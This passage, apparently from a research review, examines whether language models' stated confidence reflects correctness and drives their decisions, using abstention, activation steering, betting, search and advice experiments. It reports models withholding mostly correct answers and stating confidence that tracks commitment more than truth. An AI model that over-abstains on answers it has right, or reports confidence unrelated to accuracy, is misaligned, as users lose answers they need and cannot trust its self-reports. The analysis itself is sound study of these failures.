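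The substitution results are not necessarily evidence against a stored evaluation, because a model that has learned a false fact can evaluate its answer and still prefer the false one. If what Qwen has learned favors "architect", then substituting either "politician" or "priest" should lower its confidence. The result for "board game" is harder to explain this way. An evaluation of how well an answer fits the question should rate "board game" far below "priest" as an occupation, but the changes in the score for these two substitutions differed by only about one point.

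### Whether the stored signal is a self-evaluation

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation. Alternatively, the stored signal may reflect only the type of question, so that Gemma gives high ratings to questions about capital cities and low ones to questions about minor composers. The signal would then be query-level rather than response-level confidence. For reasoning models, *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence stated before the reasoning as query-level and confidence stated after the answer as response-level.

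The results for Gemma indicate that its confidence ratings depend on the answer, not just the question. The colon before the answer comes after the whole question, so its activations could carry the question's type and difficulty, but they accounted for only about 20% of the variation in ratings.

Kim and Kang tested this more directly by keeping the question the same and changing the answer. The models' confidence averaged only 18% for answers taken from unrelated questions. But they gave the correct answer just 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 22% of pairs the correct answer got less confidence than the wrong one, and in 46% it got the same. The models' stated confidence seems to depend on whether the answer is the right kind of thing, but only weakly on whether it is true.

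Stated confidence also depended on how an answer was worded. On TriviaQA, using the reference spelling of a correct answer instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 11 points. The models themselves had also used the reference form much more often, so familiarity with the phrase may explain some of the difference. When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it stated about as much confidence in its own answer as in the correct one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a related claim in its title.

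Another possibility is that models learn habits of speech, such as saying "90%" after most answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a teenager's writing and state their confidence. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across the models, and DeepSeek V4's ratings had a standard deviation of only about 5 points around 88. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The rating was a much better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. This is one narrow task, and models may rely more on a default number when they have little evidence.

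A model's activations can also represent stated confidence separately from accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one probe for each on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. The probes accounted for 85% of the variation in stated confidence and 55% of the variation in accuracy. Their directions were almost at right angles, so moving the activations along one direction would hardly change the other probe's output. A signal in the activations could therefore reliably control stated confidence without closely tracking accuracy.

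Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for training texts that influence the confidence a model states. For each answer, they retrieved ten texts with words similar to the question and answer, and ten with words similar to the request for a confidence rating. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on that text would adjust the network with how training on the model's full response would adjust it. The texts similar to the question and answer had more influence in only 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, compared with 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B.

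Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate expressions of certainty without grounding them in the subject. But the ratios hardly changed when they left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method mostly measures influence on the rest of the text. Because they search for training texts by shared words, they can also miss relevant texts that use different words.

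The evidence supports calling the stored signal a coarse evaluation of the answer, but not a "self-evaluation". A network computes the same activations from the same preceding text, whoever wrote it, so Kumaran and colleagues could study answers by pasting them into a new prompt. However, labeling an answer with its source can change the model's confidence. Kim and Kang cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which chat models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

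## Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence signal can predict a model's mistakes even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether models use these signals, researchers give them choices that should depend on confidence: whether to answer or abstain, which way to bet, whether to search for the answer, and whether to change their answer when someone disagrees.

### An option to abstain

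*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, tested four models on the same 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions several times. In Phase 1, the models had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded the calibrated answer probability and the verbal confidence. In Phase 2, they added a fifth option for abstaining. Because the models couldn't abstain in Phase 1, the decision to abstain could not have affected the confidence measured there.

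GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The less confident it had been in Phase 1, the more often it abstained, roughly following the curve

P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((*C* − 77) ÷ 20))

Here *C* is the calibrated answer probability from Phase 1, in percent. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, which the paper calls its implicit threshold. On the curve, the chance of abstaining falls gradually, from 73% at a confidence of 57% to 27% at a confidence of 97%.

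Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text, with an effect about ten times as large as any of theirs. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

GPT-4o also gained little by abstaining. It declined to answer more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, a model with that AUROC would be correct on about 94% of the answers it kept if it kept only its most confident 43%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports lower AUROCs, from 0.62 to 0.80, for a group of models that includes GPT-4o,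 and the same calculation then gives an accuracy of 73 to 86%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's preferred answer changed between the two phases on 18% of questions, but its logits seem to have held more information than it used to decide whether to answer.

The prompt may explain part of this. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, along with the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. A model could therefore abstain because none of the options seemed to fit. A different prompt might well have produced a threshold other than 77%. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that readily abstain when they can.

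### Raising and lowering confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention could come from something that affects both, so in Phase 3 the researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, half where it had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and half where it had only weakly preferred it. They used the difference in average activations between the two halves as the steering direction and applied it at the last token of the prompt.

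On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering. The additional answers it gave when steered toward high confidence were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than the rest.

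The researchers attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstention to the real options, and another 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The larger figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gemma always gave its most probable option and so abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than every real option. A shift in probability from abstention to the real options is therefore very close to the decision itself.

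The steering direction has a similar problem, because the researchers selected questions by how strongly Gemma favored its answer over abstaining. A direction that made Gemma less likely to abstain without changing its confidence in its answer could have had much the same effect. A cleaner test would take the direction from a run in which the model couldn't abstain, as a later experiment on Gemma 4 did.

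### Telling a model where to draw the line

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to judge its chance of being right without writing it down, and to abstain if this fell below a stated threshold. The threshold ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. If a model followed the instruction perfectly, it would switch from answering to abstaining where the threshold equaled its confidence. GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when

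threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent, and leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. At 100% confidence, it did so at a threshold of 82%. At 54% confidence, it abstained about half the time even at a threshold of zero, which amounts to an instruction never to abstain. GPT-4o therefore abstained too readily at every level of confidence.

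An extra point of confidence offset a 1.80-point rise in the threshold for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. The paper suggests that the models differ in how they implicitly weigh mistakes against unnecessary abstentions. The way confidence was measured could also contribute to these differences. Calibration divided GPT-4o's logits by 4.1, which brought its confidences closer together. If its decisions depend on a less compressed signal, each point of calibrated confidence will appear to offset more than one point of threshold.

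Whether a model followed the threshold depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma can apply a stated threshold under a suitable prompt, but not that it usually will.

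### A good ranking with a badly placed threshold

Kumaran and colleagues tested abstention with a single threshold in their July 2026 work on answer logits. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had judged which of two gray patches in each image had the higher contrast. They showed it each image again with its answer and asked whether to give that answer to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, "although this will disappoint the user".

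Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. Kumaran and colleagues call this policy near-optimal, but 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right. If each one's chance of being correct had been below 60%, at most about 60% of them would have been right.

Qwen's choice of which answers to withhold did track its confidence. The size of the answer-logit difference, |LD|, predicted which answers Qwen would withhold with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the actual difference in contrast, and it still predicted abstention among images of similar difficulty. On 91.6% of trials, Qwen's decisions also matched those of a rule that withheld the answers with the lowest |LD|. If the rule withheld the same share of answers as Qwen, agreement by chance would be about 78%, because both would withhold most answers. Under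 the same assumption, about two-thirds of the answers Qwen gave were among those with the highest |LD|.

The threshold, however, was in the wrong place. The formula behind the Behavioral Alignment Score makes 60% the right threshold when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1.5 and an abstention earns nothing. With those points, Qwen's policy earned about 123 per 1,000 trials, while committing to every answer would have earned 922 − 1.5 × 78, or 805. Qwen withheld a large group of answers, and 91.2% of them were right. Withholding them raises the score only if a wrong answer loses more than ten times what a right answer earns.

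Kumaran and colleagues chose a prompt wording that made Qwen commit to some answers and withhold others, not one meant to test whether it could apply a 60% rule. In early trials, more permissive prompts made it commit to almost every answer, and stricter ones made it withhold almost every answer. The 60% in the prompt seems to have made Qwen more cautious in general, rather than serving as a threshold that it compared with its confidence. An evaluation that reported only the accuracy of committed answers would miss this failure.

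### The decision–truth gap

In the four-phase study, verbal confidence was worse than calibrated answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for answer probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026) examines why.

In its experiments, the model answers a question and states its confidence without hearing anything about abstention. A later prompt shows the model its answer and asks it either to commit, so that a fictitious user sees the answer, or to say "I don't know". The paper then compares how well the earlier confidence predicts each of two outcomes:

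decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model later commits to had higher confidence than one it later withholds. If this is 0.75 and the AUROC for correctness is 0.59, the gap is +0.16. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is correct.

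The gap averaged +0.16 for verbal confidence over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. It was about zero for calibrated answer probability over the 23 combinations where the researchers could measure it. The result for verbal confidence held with a neutral prompt without the warning to be cautious. The models' decisions were still related to correctness, since they abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every combination.

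### What a threshold alone would produce

A positive gap between the AUROC for predicting abstention and the AUROC for predicting correctness doesn't by itself show that verbal confidence measures something other than the chance of being correct. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers 60% confidence and the other half 80%, and withholds answers with confidence below 70%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong. The gap is therefore +0.38.

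The paper tries to solve this problem by removing the evidence about correctness from verbal confidence. In non-reasoning models, the best available measure of that evidence was calibrated answer probability. The analysis predicts verbal confidence from answer probability, then tests the residual, which is the stated confidence minus the prediction. For example, if the answer probability predicts a stated confidence of 75% and the model states 90%, the residual is +15 points. The analysis also does the reverse, predicting answer probability from verbal confidence and testing that residual. The table gives median AUROCs over eight combinations of model and question set.

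| Signal | AUROC for abstention | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, minus what answer probability predicts | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Answer probability, minus what verbal confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part of verbal confidence that answer probability doesn't predict still helped to predict abstention, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The paper argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, this part would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. It concludes that verbal confidence includes a readiness to commit to an answer that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

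That argument holds only if the noise affects the report but not the decision. Suppose every answer has a 70% chance of being right and an answer probability of 70%, but the model estimates its chance of being right at 60% for a random half of the answers and 80% for the rest. It reports these estimates and withholds every answer it estimates below 70%. The residuals are −10 and +10 points. They predict abstention perfectly but don't predict correctness at all, which is an extreme version of the paper's result. Yet the model is still acting on an estimate of correctness, although a poor one.

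The residual analysis gives no sign that verbal confidence contains much extra evidence about the truth. It also makes a random slip in choosing the rating an unlikely explanation, because the rating and the decision came from separate prompts, so a slip in the rating would not affect the decision. Something stable about the question and answer, such as how familiar a phrase is, must affect both.

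Changing the stakes could help researchers tell whether a model's stated confidence is a mistaken estimate of its correctness or a readiness to commit to an answer. Before asking for its confidence, they could tell the model that a mistake would have serious consequences. The stated confidence should then stay the same if it is an estimate of correctness, and fall if it is a readiness to commit.

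Under either explanation, a model that states 90% confidence when its answer probability suggests 75% is more likely to keep its answer than if it had stated 75%, but no more likely to be right.

### The decision in the activations

In the same paper, a probe on the activations of Gemma 4 31B predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain. The activations came from the token after the answer, before the prompt about abstaining. In Gemma 3, the newline at this position carried information about stated confidence. At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for verbal confidence and answer probability combined. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

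Most of the information about the decision appeared after Gemma had answered. At the last token of the question, the probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.68, and the probe for correctness was almost at chance. The later activations fell into two fairly distinct clusters instead of spreading evenly along a scale. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma later withheld.

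The comparison between 0.94 and 0.66 has the same threshold problem. Gemma computes its decision from the question and its answer, so its activations could in principle predict the decision perfectly, but whether the answer is right also depends on facts that Gemma may never have learned. Even an ideal observer that abstained below a fixed confidence would show a large difference between the two probes.

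The directions of the two probes are harder to explain this way. An ideal observer would use one signal for both purposes, but the two directions in Gemma 4 were almost exactly at right angles. This suggests that the model's decision depends largely on something other than the correctness signal the probe detected. But part of the angle may be an artifact, because a weak probe's direction is noisy, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a noisy direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other.

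Steering gives more direct evidence. The paper constructs one direction from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low answer probability, then removes from each the part it shares with the other. Steering Gemma 4 toward low verbal confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it toward high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. These directions came from activations recorded before the model could abstain, so they avoid the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment on Gemma 3. Steering along the answer-probability direction also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, so its decisions to abstain seem to depend on both kinds of confidence.

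### Reasoning models

The gap also appears in models that write out their reasoning. The June 2026 paper tested Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode on four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with free-form answers. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

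Answer probability had a median gap of −0.03 in the seven combinations where the researchers could measure it. It is a weaker reference here because it saturates once the reasoning trace has determined the answer. In four of the seven combinations, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than answer probability did.

This weakness also limits the residual analysis. Verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after the paper controlled for answer probability and actual correctness. But controlling for a poor measure of the evidence leaves most of the evidence's influence in verbal confidence. The results for reasoning models therefore confirm the gap, but they provide less support for the claim that it has a cause unrelated to the truth.

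### Bets, searches and challenges

Abstention is a simple way to act on confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three other actions and found an "action-belief gap".

In the betting experiment, a model first gave its probability for a future event taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. It then saw the market's probability and decided how to bet up to $100. Suppose it believes an event has an 80% chance and the market says 60%. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents but is worth 80 cents to the model, so it should bet on the event. If its goal is to maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which penalizes large losses, the best stake is

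(belief − market price) ÷ (1 − market price)

which comes to half its capital, or $50. If the market said 90%, the model should bet against the event, even though it considers the event likely.

Each model bet on the side favored by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side in most of their bets. Most models could do the arithmetic, since six of the seven always picked the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also chose exactly the right stake.

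Bets on the opposite side would not result from sensibly treating the market price as evidence and moving one's belief toward it. If the model in the example lowered its belief from 80% to 70%, the best stake would fall to $25 but stay on the same side. Some models may instead have bet on whichever outcome was likely according to the market price, mistaking a likely outcome for a good bet at that price.

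In the search experiment, the models answered trivia questions and were allowed to use a tool, which the prompt described as reliably correct, only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues scored each model from −1 to +1 on whether it used the tool less often as its confidence rose, without requiring any particular threshold. Most scores were positive but well short of 1. They were close to zero for Llama's confidence from token probabilities and Mistral's verbal confidence.

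In the last experiment, Pal and colleagues told a model that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether it changed the answer. Models were somewhat more likely to keep answers in which they had more confidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this most consistently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were no more consistent than the small open models. Asking the open models to state a percentage after their first answer raised their consistency by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

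Pal and colleagues also report that better calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this result can't show that the two are unrelated. A weak relationship is also to be expected in the search and challenge experiments, because their consistency scores depend only on the order of a model's confidences, which calibration error doesn't measure.

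### Changing an answer after advice

A user who says "that's incorrect" gives the model some evidence, but how much the model should change its confidence depends on the user's reliability, which is unspecified. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by stating how accurate the model's adviser is.

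In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. In half the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which advice should change a model's confidence. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The adviser's odds of being right are 7 to 3, so the new odds for Gemma's answer are 4 × 3 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 to 1. Gemma's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the same adviser agreed, its confidence should rise to 90%. Because confidence should fall by 17 points after disagreement but rise by only 10 after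 agreement, the study divides each observed change by the change that Bayes' rule gives.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or was missing. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were only random variation, because the researchers sampled answers at temperature 1. But the study also reports that seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it, even though the answer gave no new information about the city.

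The study also reports that models gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, compared with advice that agreed. The same model can therefore be too reluctant to change an answer it can see and too easily swayed by criticism. Confidence can still have an influence despite these tendencies, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* cites work from the same group in which confidence predicted changes of mind. But if seeing an answer changes how firmly a model holds it, confidence measured before the conversation may differ from the confidence the model acts on.

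### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies' different standards of success. The abstention studies test whether confidence predicts behavior better than chance or difficulty does, while Pal and colleagues measure how far behavior falls short of perfect consistency. A moderate relationship can meet the first standard and still fall short of the second. For example, GPT-4o's abstentions depended on its confidence, but so loosely that Pal and colleagues might well have called them inconsistent.

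The studies also measure confidence differently. The abstention studies take answer probabilities from the same multiple-choice questions on which the model later abstains. Pal and colleagues use agreement across samples, a stated percentage, or token probabilities from a separate true-or-false or yes-or-no question. They consider it plausible that none of these is the confidence the model acts on, but also that models have no single fixed confidence. The decision–truth gap suggests that the choice of signal matters, since verbal confidence and answer probability relate differently to the same decisions.

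How well models act on their confidence also depends on the kind of action. A model can withhold its weakest answers just by ranking them, but to follow a 60% rule or bet against a market, it has to compare its confidence with an outside number. Studies of both abstention and betting find that models do this badly. GPT-4o abstained even when its confidence was far above the threshold, Qwen withheld answers of which 91.2% were correct, and several models bet on the wrong side of the market price.

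The results on search are harder to reconcile with those on abstention. Deciding when to search, like deciding when to abstain, requires only that a model rank questions by confidence, yet some models' use of search was almost unrelated to their confidence. Those models were small and dated from 2024, and post-training may have taught them to call or avoid tools largely regardless of confidence. An experiment could test whether the type of action explains the difference by giving the same model both a search tool and an option to abstain, on the same questions and with the same measure of confidence.

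A developer who can read a model's answer probabilities can have a program apply the threshold instead of relying on the model to do it. The program can calibrate the probabilities on questions with known answers, then withhold every answer whose calibrated probability is below 60%. On the contrast task, where Qwen's answer logits gave well-calibrated confidences after temperature scaling, this method would have released most of the correct answers that Qwen withheld.
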